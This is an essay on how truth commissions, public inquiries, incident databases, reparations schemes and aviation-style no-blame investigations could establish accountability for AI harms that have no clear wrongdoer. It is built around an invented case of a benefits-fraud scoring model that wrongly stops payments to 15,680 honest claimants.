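# Retrospective accountability for AI incidents without a clear individual wrongdoer

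## AI incidents without a clear wrongdoer

Retrospective accountability means finding out what happened after a harm, deciding who should answer for it, and working out what should change. Courts do much of this work by looking for a person or company that broke a duty. This works well when a driver runs a red light, but badly for many harms that involve artificial intelligence. For example, one firm might sell data, another might train a model on it, a public body might buy the model, and a contractor might integrate it into a service. People could then lose their income even though nobody involved did anything a court would recognise as a wrong.

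Societies have other ways of examining past harm, most of them developed for other kinds of disaster. Four have attracted interest for AI: the truth commission (with its relative, the public inquiry), the public record of incidents, the reparations scheme, and the no-blame investigation used after plane crashes. Any of them can produce an accurate account of the past, but it is harder to say whether anyone will then build systems differently.

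### Incidents and near misses

The usual starting point is a draft definition proposed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD leaves each country to decide which incidents it wants to address.

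This definition is deliberately broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and lost money counts as harm to property. The harm can come before anyone uses the system, for example when a developer trains a model on copyrighted work. Perset and Aranda also chose the words "series of events" so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. This matters a great deal for the cases here, because a mistaken decision about one person's rent money seems minor to everyone else, but fifteen thousand such decisions are a scandal.

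A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses separately from incidents, as "AI hazards", a category for things that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by volunteers and editors, accepts "near harm" alongside harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that this is the main difference between them, and that mandatory reporting laws use still narrower definitions. It also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. A near miss exposes the same weakness as an accident without harming anyone, but because nobody is harmed, nobody outside the organisation will complain, and the lesson is lost unless an insider reports it.

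### How ordinary decisions add up

Structural fault lies in rules, incentives, divisions of labour and accumulated decisions rather than in one person's wrongful act.

A benefits agency pays 400,000 people. About 8,000 of them (2%) receive too much because they misreported something. The agency has few investigators, so it buys a model that gives each claimant a risk score.

The data supplier sells the earnings records that feed the model. It matches records to people by name and date of birth, which occasionally merges two people's records. The supplier documents the error rate, which is typical for the industry.

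The developer trains the model on the agency's old investigations. Honest claimants far outnumber misreporters, so the developer tests the model on a sample with equal numbers of each. In that sample, the model catches 90% of the misreporters and wrongly flags 4% of the honest claimants. The sales summary gives an accuracy of 93%, which is correct for that sample.

A contractor, the integrator, then connects the model to the agency's old payment software. The developer meant a high score to prompt a closer look, but the software has only one status for a case under review, and that status also stops the payment. The contract does not cover rewriting the software, so a high score now stops the person's payment.

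The caseworker has twelve minutes per file. Her screen shows a red mark and no reason for it. She asks the claimant for payslips from three years ago and, following the manual, records a debt if nothing arrives within 21 days.

The minister promised to cut overpayments and approved the purchase based on a business case that included the 93% figure. Every month he receives the numbers of cases opened and debts recorded, and both look good. Appeals go to a different department, which counts them separately.

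The model is then used on the real population, in which 98 out of 100 people are honest. It performs exactly as it did in the test, catching 7,200 of the 8,000 misreporters and wrongly flagging 4% of the 392,000 honest people, which is 15,680 people. As a result, more than two thirds of the people whose payments stop have done nothing wrong.

Who is the culprit? Each of the five can give a decent account of what they did, and each could have made the harm smaller. None of them saw the whole chain. The fault sits in a purchasing rule that asked for accuracy and not for the number of false alarms, in a contract that stopped short of the payment software, in a target that rewarded recorded debts, and in an appeals count that never reached the minister. Somebody can change every one of those things, which is the practical reason for going to the trouble of locating them. (Whether the five also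 share some moral responsibility is a question on which philosophers disagree.)

Incident reporting forms can also miss a major cause of harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, ask people reporting an incident how the AI system relates to the harm. The options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Someone reporting the benefits case honestly could select several of these and still leave out the payment software, which caused most of the harm.

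### Three situations that look alike from outside

The facts are less clear than this in real cases, including the benefits scandals. At least three quite different situations can lead to the same people receiving the same letters.

Perhaps nobody did wrong, because everyone met the standards of the time and could not reasonably have known better. The story above is close to this, though a strict reader might say the developer should have thought about how rare misreporting is.

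An incident may also result from many people's small wrongs. Suppose an analyst at the developer noticed that the 93% figure would mislead but kept quiet because the client had not asked. The integrator skipped a trial run to meet a deadline, and the caseworker stopped opening the files and approved them in batches. Each of them perhaps deserves a reprimand, but it would be absurd to blame any one of them for all 15,680 wrongful flags.

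Alternatively, someone did serious wrong and the organisation is hiding it. In the second month, a programme director receives a memo with the arithmetic above, tells its author to withdraw it, and keeps the system running for another year. The director is a wrongdoer, and talk of "systemic failure" is a cover story. The main danger of talking about structural fault is that guilty people can use it to hide what they did.

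The evidence that would show whether someone was at fault, such as a memo, a test log or an email about a deadline, sits inside the organisations involved. An inquiry can therefore conclude that there was no clear wrongdoer, but it cannot safely start from that assumption. Knowing whose system it was does little to help outsiders hold anyone accountable. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that identifiable responsible parties did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The sample leans towards incidents that journalists choose to cover, so the proportions may not hold for AI incidents in general, but the pattern is enough to show that identifying the company does not ensure accountability.

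AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), someone investigating an incident that involves an agent is likely to need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers and deployers hold nearly all of this, so what an accountability process can make them hand over matters at least as much as its stated purpose.

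### The four processes

A truth commission is a temporary official body that a country sets up, by law or presidential decree, usually after a dictatorship or a civil war. It investigates a pattern of abuses over years rather than a single event, which is how Amnesty International (2021) distinguishes it from other inquiries. Most of its evidence comes from statements by victims and witnesses, often thousands of them. Commissions increasingly also have powers to summon witnesses and to search and seize, according to *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), published by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR). A witness who must testify against himself may get "use immunity", which means prosecutors cannot use his statement against him but can still charge him on other evidence. This protects him much less than amnesty, which by 2006 only South Africa's commission had clear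 power to grant. The work ends in a public report, and the International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises such bodies, warns in *Reports That Transform* (2025) that people will judge the commission by it. Most governments only have to consider the report's recommendations. OHCHR counted two exceptions, El Salvador and Sierra Leone, where the government had agreed in advance to be bound by them.

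The public inquiry does a similar job in peacetime, often for one scandal or disaster. Under the United Kingdom's *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005), a minister may set one up when events cause public concern, so a government sometimes commissions an inquiry into itself. The chair can order people to attend and produce evidence. The Commons Library's *Statutory public inquiries* (2022), a briefing for members of parliament, lists this power and its accompanying legal safeguards among the main advantages of statutory inquiries. An inquiry may not decide civil or criminal liability. The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* acknowledge that the public often feels strongly that it should, but describe its job as establishing facts and recommending how to prevent a repeat. Ministers then decide what to do with the recommendations.

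An incident record takes the fewest resources of the four, and anyone can run one, including charities, international organisations and regulators. The AI Incident Database works from news reports and cannot demand anything from anyone. It has no witnesses to protect, so it does not need the safe harbour that some other reporting systems offer, which is a legal promise of reduced or no penalties for people who report in good faith. Others can search its entries, but nobody has to act on them. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents have received an official response since the database's editors began tagging such responses. Legal reporting duties reach further where they exist, but they also have gaps. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider investigates its own incident, and the legal analysis in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies no specific requirement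 for providers of AI systems to report the result.

Reparations are measures owed to people who were wronged: money, the return of what they lost, rehabilitation, acknowledgement, and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. A redress scheme provides some of these through an administrative office instead of individual trials. A government or company normally funds it, and administrators decide claims using the claimant's papers and the payer's own files. Claimants typically have to show that they belong to the harmed group. In a no-fault scheme, the payer must pay without proof that anyone was negligent, so staff have little to fear from it, but claimants may have to give up the right to sue. In the invented case, the 15,680 could have their money back long before anyone learned whether a director had concealed a memo. But the memo will not come to light through a scheme that does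 not investigate it, and a guarantee of non-repetition is reliable only if someone is willing to check that it is kept.

A no-blame investigation aims only to prevent a recurrence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) sets the rules for such investigations in aviation. Each member state keeps a permanent investigating authority that is independent of the aviation regulators and takes no instructions from anyone. Its investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, call witnesses, and read the manufacturer's and airline's records. Nobody may use witness statements for other purposes unless a court or other competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to this and future investigations. The final report keeps individuals anonymous. The recipient of a safety recommendation does not have to follow it, but has 90 days to report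 what it is doing or explain why it is doing nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether they find the reply adequate.

This system suits the benefits case rather well, because an investigator with access to the payment software would fairly quickly find the status that stops people's money. It suits the buried memo badly. In the United States, transportation investigators step back when a tragedy turns out to be a crime, and local police or the FBI take the lead, as NTSB's *The Investigative Process* explains. The system also depends on keeping airlines, regulators and investigators separate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, applies this point to AI, warning that when the same actors play several of these roles, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them.

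### What a change in practice looks like

After a scandal, almost everyone says that lessons have been learned, so it helps to decide in advance what would count. A change in development practice is something an outsider could in principle inspect. In the benefits case, the developer might change its release test so that no model ships until someone has calculated the false alarms for the real population. The agency might withdraw the product. Parliament might require a person to make a decision and write down the reason before any payment stops. Or the agency might start checking a random sample of flagged files each month, and still be doing so four years later under a different minister and with a smaller budget.

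The last of these is the hardest to meet. Organisations readily add controls in the month after a bad headline, but the controls erode as deadlines return. An apology, a training day or a government's statement that it accepts a recommendation in principle may matter a lot to the people harmed, but none of them counts as a change in this sense, because none of them establishes how the next system will be built.

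Existing records are poor at showing what was done after an incident and why. The reporting format that Perset and colleagues designed has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, and the field for action taken afterwards is optional. Even a good record of actions may not show what caused them, because a product withdrawn after an inquiry may have been withdrawn over a lawsuit, a newspaper campaign, or the release of a cheaper model.

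This is why the evidence on the four processes comes in so many kinds, and why agreement between kinds is worth more than a strong result in any one of them. Philosophical and legal arguments can establish that a process treats victims and staff fairly, but not whether it prevents further incidents. Aviation has records of safety recommendations and the replies to them, but flying became safer for many reasons at once, which makes the effect of the recommendations hard to isolate. Comparisons of countries with and without truth commissions are complicated by differences that existed before any commission sat. Case histories of public inquiries let a reader trace one finding to one law or one abandoned system, though the published cases are hardly typical. Payment records give exact amounts but contain almost nothing about software. Incident databases cover many cases in little detail, whereas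 AI developers' reports on their own incidents are detailed but involve an obvious conflict of interest. Statistical studies and experiments on how organisations learn from accidents come closest to isolating a cause, but usually in organisations very different from AI companies.

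## Arguments about shared responsibility

### Many hands

Each of the five parties in the hypothetical benefits case could blame the other four. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

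When no individual is clearly at fault, people usually assign all responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejects both. A minister who publicly takes full responsibility seldom suffers much for it, and the announcement tends to end the search for others at fault. If only the organisation is held responsible for the harm, its members are either all blamed equally or all excused, whatever each of them did.

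In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) prefers the ordinary test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. He argues that this test catches more people than one might expect, provided that investigators describe the outcome narrowly. For example, nobody single-handedly caused the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that safety equipment might fail. Ignorance also excuses less than it seems to, because some failures are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them and take precautions, even without knowing who will slip up or when.

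Nobody in the benefits case caused all 15,680 wrongful flags, but an investigator can find and date two relevant decisions. Somebody decided that a high score would set the one status that also stops a payment, and somebody put the 93% figure into a business case without asking how many honest people the model would flag.

Even after everyone has received their share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson accepts this and proposes giving people new duties for the future, which he calls "design responsibility". Investigators separate personal errors from structural faults, and the organisation then appoints named overseers to monitor and correct the structure. If the overseers neglect this duty and another failure occurs, it will be clear who is to blame.

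Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. According to Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies that own their products without being liable for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to tell which individuals were responsible.

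### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands comes from the number of people involved. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that a learning machine can leave nobody responsible even when the only candidates are the manufacturer and the operator.

Matthias's main premise is that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour,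 so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have foreseen it.

Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to make everyone share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Anyone who accepts that a responsibility gap exists therefore has an argument for no-fault compensation.

The argument is much weaker for the benefits model, which had the same error rates in use as in the test. Nobody could have predicted which honest claimants it would flag, but anyone could have calculated from the test results that there would be about 15,680 of them. Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind in a footnote and dismisses it, because a good average is no guarantee against a particular error. This is true, but the official who approves the purchase is accepting an error rate he can find out, rather than deciding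 about a particular claimant. Matthias comes close to conceding this when he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

When witnesses tell an inquiry that nobody could have predicted the outcome, the inquiry should ask which outcome they mean. There may be a gap in responsibility for a single decision by the machine, but somebody controlled the choice to use the machine and to make no plan for the people it gets wrong.

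### The nearest human

Matthias feared that no one would be held responsible for a machine's errors, whereas Elish is concerned that the wrong person will be. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

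One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The clogged pipe that set off the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and management had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error.

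Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning then made recovery harder. The aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the warning, which came back on whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can officially have failed.

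The caseworker with twelve minutes per file is in a similar position. Her name is on the decision letter, and the claimants may never have heard of the integrator. An investigator who takes Elish seriously would first establish what the caseworker could see and what she had the authority to change, and would distrust explanations offered in the first fortnight. (After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, press coverage turned to the safety driver fairly quickly.)

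Elish does not claim that operators are always blameless or always blamed. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 accidents, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A handful of accidents can show how operators come to be blamed unfairly, but not how often this happens.

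### Responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, a work of political theory, Young (2006) proposes that people can be responsible for an injustice without being guilty of anything. Her main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney buys from an importer, who passes the retailer's specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hires a contractor, who divides the work among many factories and home workers. The factory owner says he is close to bankruptcy and has no choice about wages. The shopper says she has never met the workers. Young thinks both have a point, but that neither can say the injustice has nothing to do with them.

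Her argument has three steps:

- Some injustices result from many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules.
- Nobody can trace which person's act caused which part of such an injustice.
- Those who take part in a shared system expect justice from one another, so they owe something to the people it harms.

They have a responsibility to join with others in changing the system. Young calls this the social connection model and contrasts it with the liability model, which is used to find someone at fault. She keeps liability for people who broke the rules, such as a manager who hires thugs to beat workers. But liability is judged by departures from normal practice, and her model lets us ask whether normal practice is itself acceptable. Her model fits the benefits case well because the data supplier's error rate was typical for the industry, and many managers would consider a target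 that rewards recorded debts ordinary.

The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* lists four criteria that Young later suggested for dividing the work of addressing an injustice among those responsible: how much power they have over it, how much it privileges them, how strong an interest they have in ending it, and how well they can act together. As Gunnemyr explains in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, people are responsible if they take part in the process that produces the injustice, and the four criteria then guide what each should do.

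In the benefits case, the minister has the most power, because he can have the payment software rewritten. The developer is privileged, since it profits from each sale. The people who lost their payments have the strongest interest, and they know things about the process that nobody in the ministry does. Young would count them among the responsible, without blaming them. A caseworkers' union is already organized, so it can act collectively at short notice. An inquiry that followed Young would end with a list of who can change what, and would deal with any culprits separately.

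Critics doubt that Young needed a new kind of responsibility. She worried that blaming one party lets the others off. The review essay argues that it does not, since the law can hold two people liable if each lights a fire big enough to burn down a house, and a factory owner's guilt does not excuse the companies that demanded ever lower costs. Young also expected blame to make people defensive, so that they look for excuses instead of helping. The essay's counterexample is the campaign against sweatshops, where blaming companies like Nike made it easier to mobilise shoppers.

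### Does structure let executives off?

Talk of structural fault can still shelter the guilty, as in the case of the buried memo.

Thompson gives an example in which avoiding blame also damaged structural reform. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have broken the commission apart. Its report blamed a "failure of imagination" and found that agencies had failed to share information, without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson complains that a reader who wants to redesign the responsible offices cannot tell which ones they are. Congress ignored many of the commission's recommendations and weakened others.

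Thompson thinks the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill did better because it was more independent of the political parties and had more relevant expertise. It traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and found that government officials had missed many chances to redesign the regulatory system. The agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to promote it, and the government split the agency into three. Thompson calls his cases illustrative sketches, and the agency also had a long record of corruption, so the split cannot be credited to the commission alone. Still, the comparison suggests that naming who did what, which need not lead to punishment, helps to fix structural problems.

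Defenders of structural explanations can offer three further replies to the charge that they let executives off.

A court can treat a company as a single agent and make it pay, even if no employee did anything seriously wrong. This keeps firms from escaping responsibility, but executives can still escape it. Thompson supports penalties on organisations but objects to relying on them alone, since ordinary members bear many of the consequences and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms.

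Under strict liability, a party must pay for a harm even if it did not intend it and could not have prevented it. This closes the financial part of the responsibility gap, because the lift's maker can no longer avoid paying by showing that nobody could have predicted the lift's behaviour. Lawmakers would still have to decide which of the five parties in the benefits case should pay. Paying also does not identify the cause, so the integrator could pay in full and connect the next model to the same status.

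Some duties come with a role. A teacher has responsibilities because she is a teacher, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and Thompson's overseers are responsible in this sense. The benefits agency could require one named official to compare successful appeals with flags every month and report to the minister. If she failed to do this, she could not excuse herself by blaming the system.

Role duties seem to me the best of the three answers to executives escaping responsibility, but they only help with the next incident. They can also backfire, because an official who has the duty but lacks the data or the power to stop the payments becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Thompson's proposal requires overseers to have the independence and information to do the work.

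### Repair

So far, the people who were harmed have appeared almost only as evidence. Research on responsible AI has a similar tendency. Xiao, Zou and colleagues observe in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) that much of this research has focused on identifying and auditing harms.

Wong and Rieder (2025), in *After Harm*, argue that switching off a harmful system and reversing its decisions is not enough. They draw on a study of students in Bangladesh who received algorithmically adjusted grades from British exam boards, in a controversy named after the regulator Ofqual. The boards eventually withdrew the grades. The students still felt a deep sense of injustice, and so did their teachers, whom the students had blamed for a system in which the teachers had no say. One teacher described being used as a "punching bag". (The teachers were a moral crumple zone too, though Wong and Rieder do not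 use the term.)

Their alternative is "moral repair", an idea from the philosopher Margaret Walker. It has six tasks: placing responsibility, acknowledging and addressing the harm, reaffirming the standards that the harm put in doubt, rebuilding trust in them, encouraging hope that people will follow them, and reconnecting wrongdoers and victims as far as possible. In practice this includes admissions, apologies and assurances that the harm will not recur, as well as money. Where no one is clearly responsible, the wider community has to acknowledge the harm, because a victim everyone ignores suffers a second injury.

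Wong and Rieder's proposal, which they call tentative, is a good account of what people are owed. It is vaguer about who "the community" is when 15,680 people have lost their payments. In the benefits case, the community would presumably have to be parliament or the agency. Only the second of the six tasks directly sets a requirement for the next system, through the assurance that the harm will not recur.

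In *Algorithmic reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2022) criticise the mathematical methods that developers use to make models fair, such as removing attributes like race, equalising error rates between groups, and calibrating models to differences between groups. They argue that these methods all rest on "algorithmic idealism", the belief that good data and precise mathematics can make decisions fair in a deeply unequal society. They propose "algorithmic reparation", which means building, adjusting and sometimes abolishing systems to redress historical disadvantage. Davis and Williams (2026) develop this argument in a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

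Suppose the agency's old investigators had mostly visited poor districts. A fairness team would check whether the model wrongly flags honest people there more often than elsewhere, and correct the difference. Someone following Davis and Williams would also ask why the agency investigated those districts so heavily, what it owes their residents, and whether it should score claimants at all. None of this requires a culprit, and Davis describes algorithmic bias as a problem without "obvious actors to blame".

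The book's weak point is its claim that persistent bias shows fairness methods have failed. Bias might have been worse without them, and its persistence isn't evidence that reparation would do better. The book gives a reason to try another approach but doesn't show that reparation works.

### Blame and candour

Moral repair calls for public admissions, and Thompson's approach calls for establishing who did what. Both depend on information that the organisations hold, and disclosing it can be expensive.

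Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) presents the standard economic model of an offender's choice whether to self-report. The authorities catch only some offenders, so an offender weighs a known penalty for reporting against an uncertain penalty for staying silent. If the law sets the penalty for reporting correctly, self-reporting saves enforcement resources, because the authorities need not detect those who come forward, and it reduces those offenders' risk, because they know what they will pay.

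Suppose a developer has caused a serious incident, the penalty is 100 million, and there is a 20% chance that the regulator will find out. Staying silent costs the developer 0.2 × 100 million = 20 million on average. If the penalty for developers who report is just under 20 million, a developer who cares only about the average cost will report. Deterrence hardly changes, because a developer tempted to cut corners expects to lose about the same amount with or without the reduced penalty.

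But victims can also use the report in lawsuits. Suppose the regulator charges the developer only 15 million for reporting, and the victims then win 30 million. Reporting now costs the developer 45 million. Silence has an expected cost of 0.2 × (100 + 30) = 26 million, because the developer pays the penalty and the damages only if the incident comes out. The developer therefore stays silent. Even if the regulator waived the 15 million penalty, reporting would still cost more than silence, because the lawsuits alone cost 30 million.

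People and organisations benefit from reporting an incident only if they expect reporting, including any lawsuits that follow, to harm them less than staying silent. Anything that makes an admission more useful to victims, journalists or prosecutors therefore makes admissions less likely. This conflict between blame and candour arises even if everyone involved is reasonable.

Several measures could reduce the incentive to stay silent. A regulator could raise the chance of detection. At 40%, silence in the example costs 52 million, so reporting, at 45 million, is cheaper again. This is a strong argument for giving inspectors direct access to the files. The law could also protect the report while leaving the underlying facts open to other investigators, or reduce the penalty for the person reporting, as aviation does with immunity for pilots. Strict liability might also help, because a company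 that must pay whether or not it was careless has less reason to hide a memo that proves carelessness, though it would still have a reason to hide the harm.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) discusses extensions of the basic model that cover errors, mistaken beliefs about the probability and size of sanctions, the relationship between principals and agents, and social norms. The principal-agent problem matters a lot here, because reporting might save the company money but lead to the programme director losing her job, and she may be the one who decides whether the company's lawyers ever see the memo. Social norms can encourage reporting, and some engineers will report a fault because they think it is right, whatever the consequences for them.

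The model has two omissions that are more serious for structural fault. First, it assumes that offenders know they have something to report. In the benefits case each party saw only its own part, and a reduced penalty cannot lead anyone to report a failure that nobody has pieced together. Second, it leaves out what other developers could learn from a report. The two advantages that Kaplow and Shavell identify concern the cost of enforcement and the risk to the offender, and a report can deliver both while teaching other developers nothing. The agency could admit to 15,680 wrongful flags, pay the reduced penalty, and never mention the payment software.

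We can't determine the size of these effects by argument. Young and her critics disagree about whether blame makes people defensive or gets them to act, and both accounts are plausible. I made up the 20% in the example, and a real developer would be guessing too. We have to look at places that have tried legal protection to find out whether it makes people speak more freely and whether anyone then fixes what they describe.

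## No-blame investigation in aviation

Pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes under legal protection for about fifty years, so aviation is a natural precedent to study for AI incidents. The protection gets people to report problems, but those with the power to fix a problem can hear about it for years and do nothing.

### The rules

Nearly every country belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Annex 13 to its founding treaty sets out how members should investigate accidents. The sole objective of an investigation is prevention, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

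The country where the accident happened runs the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative. Any proceedings to assign blame should be separate from the investigation. Investigators should publish their final report within twelve months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). A country may depart from ICAO's annex if it notifies the organization, so national law matters a great deal.

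In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 requires safety investigations to be kept separate from the assignment of blame. A safety recommendation never creates a presumption of blame, and member states must arrange in advance how investigators and prosecutors will handle the same evidence.

Congress created the American investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974, on the grounds that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The NTSB investigates all civil aviation accidents and selected rail, water, pipeline and road accidents (including some with automated cars). It can issue subpoenas, but according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), it cannot regulate anyone or start enforcement action. The Federal Aviation Administration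 (FAA) regulates aviation.

### From wreckage to probable cause

The NTSB had 412 employees in June 2025, too few to include an expert on every aircraft and engine. It therefore invites the organisations involved to join as "parties". These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Each must send technical staff. Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people who are claiming damages may not take part, which also excludes the families of the dead. (The NTSB has a separate office that briefs and assists them.)

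In a major investigation, specialists split into groups on subjects such as engines, flight operations or human performance. An NTSB employee chairs each group and writes a factual report, which goes into a public file. After that, the parties to the investigation can contribute only through written submissions. NTSB staff analyse the facts and draft the report. The politically appointed Board members then vote on the probable cause and recommendations, often in public for major accidents.

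In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. Investigators also examined why the bolts were missing, as NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes. Factory workers had opened the panel during repairs without the record meant to ensure that someone put the bolts back. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were complicated, and its workforce had become less experienced. The FAA's audits had not made Boeing fix repeated failures in the same process. The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, with the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing cause.

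The name "no-blame" is therefore slightly misleading. The Board identified the organisations that had failed and explained how, which is close to what Thompson wanted from the September 11 commission. It left punishment and compensation to others.

The method also does not always lead to a structural explanation. When a machine operator reversed into a railway worker in Massachusetts and killed him, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to check his path as the probable cause and listed poor communication and a missing supervisor as contributing factors. Elish would probably have treated the communication and supervision problems as the main cause and the operator's failure as a contributing factor.

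The party system has an obvious weakness, because the people who know the most about a faulty part often work for the company that made it. The NTSB can exclude a party or restrict its access. In June 2024 it ended Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive discussed unpublished details of the door panel case with reporters.

### Keeping the conclusions out of court

Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the United States Code bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Under the NTSB's regulations, "report" means only the document with the Board's conclusions, so lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports.

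A passenger suing Boeing could therefore show the jury that the bolts were missing, but would need her own experts to argue that Boeing was negligent. If the Board's view of the cause could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions, every engineer a party sent to the investigation would in effect be working for its defence from the first day. The rule reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because a company's lawyers can still read the report and plan around it.

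No-blame investigation in aviation is one practical way to handle the conflict between blame and candour. Victims need the facts but can do without the official judgement, and the law separates the two.

### Just culture

Investigators mostly arrive after a crash, so airlines and regulators depend on staff to report near misses if they are to find problems sooner. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report listed hazardous events within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise them for what they report. Authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only through the report, although national criminal law can override this.

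These rules are based on the principle of just culture, which the regulation defines. Front-line staff are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The principle protects a controller who misreads a flight number at the end of a long shift, but not one who turns up drunk.

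The hard cases lie in between. The caseworker who approved benefits files in batches knowingly broke the rules. But if twelve minutes per file was too short and all her colleagues also worked in batches, punishing her would not fix the problem. Safety specialists often ask whether someone else with the same training would have done the same in that position. The employer usually decides, and it may have its own reasons for preferring to blame an individual.

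### Confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and chart. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA.

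The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has aviation expertise and cannot penalise anyone, took it over. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

NASA's aviation safety reporting form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Analysts with flying or air traffic experience read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, keeping no copy. The analysts remove names, companies and exact times from the rest before adding it to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. NASA passes on reports of accidents or crimes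 with the names attached.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot:

- filed the report within ten days;
- did not act deliberately;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
- has had no violation on record in the previous five years.

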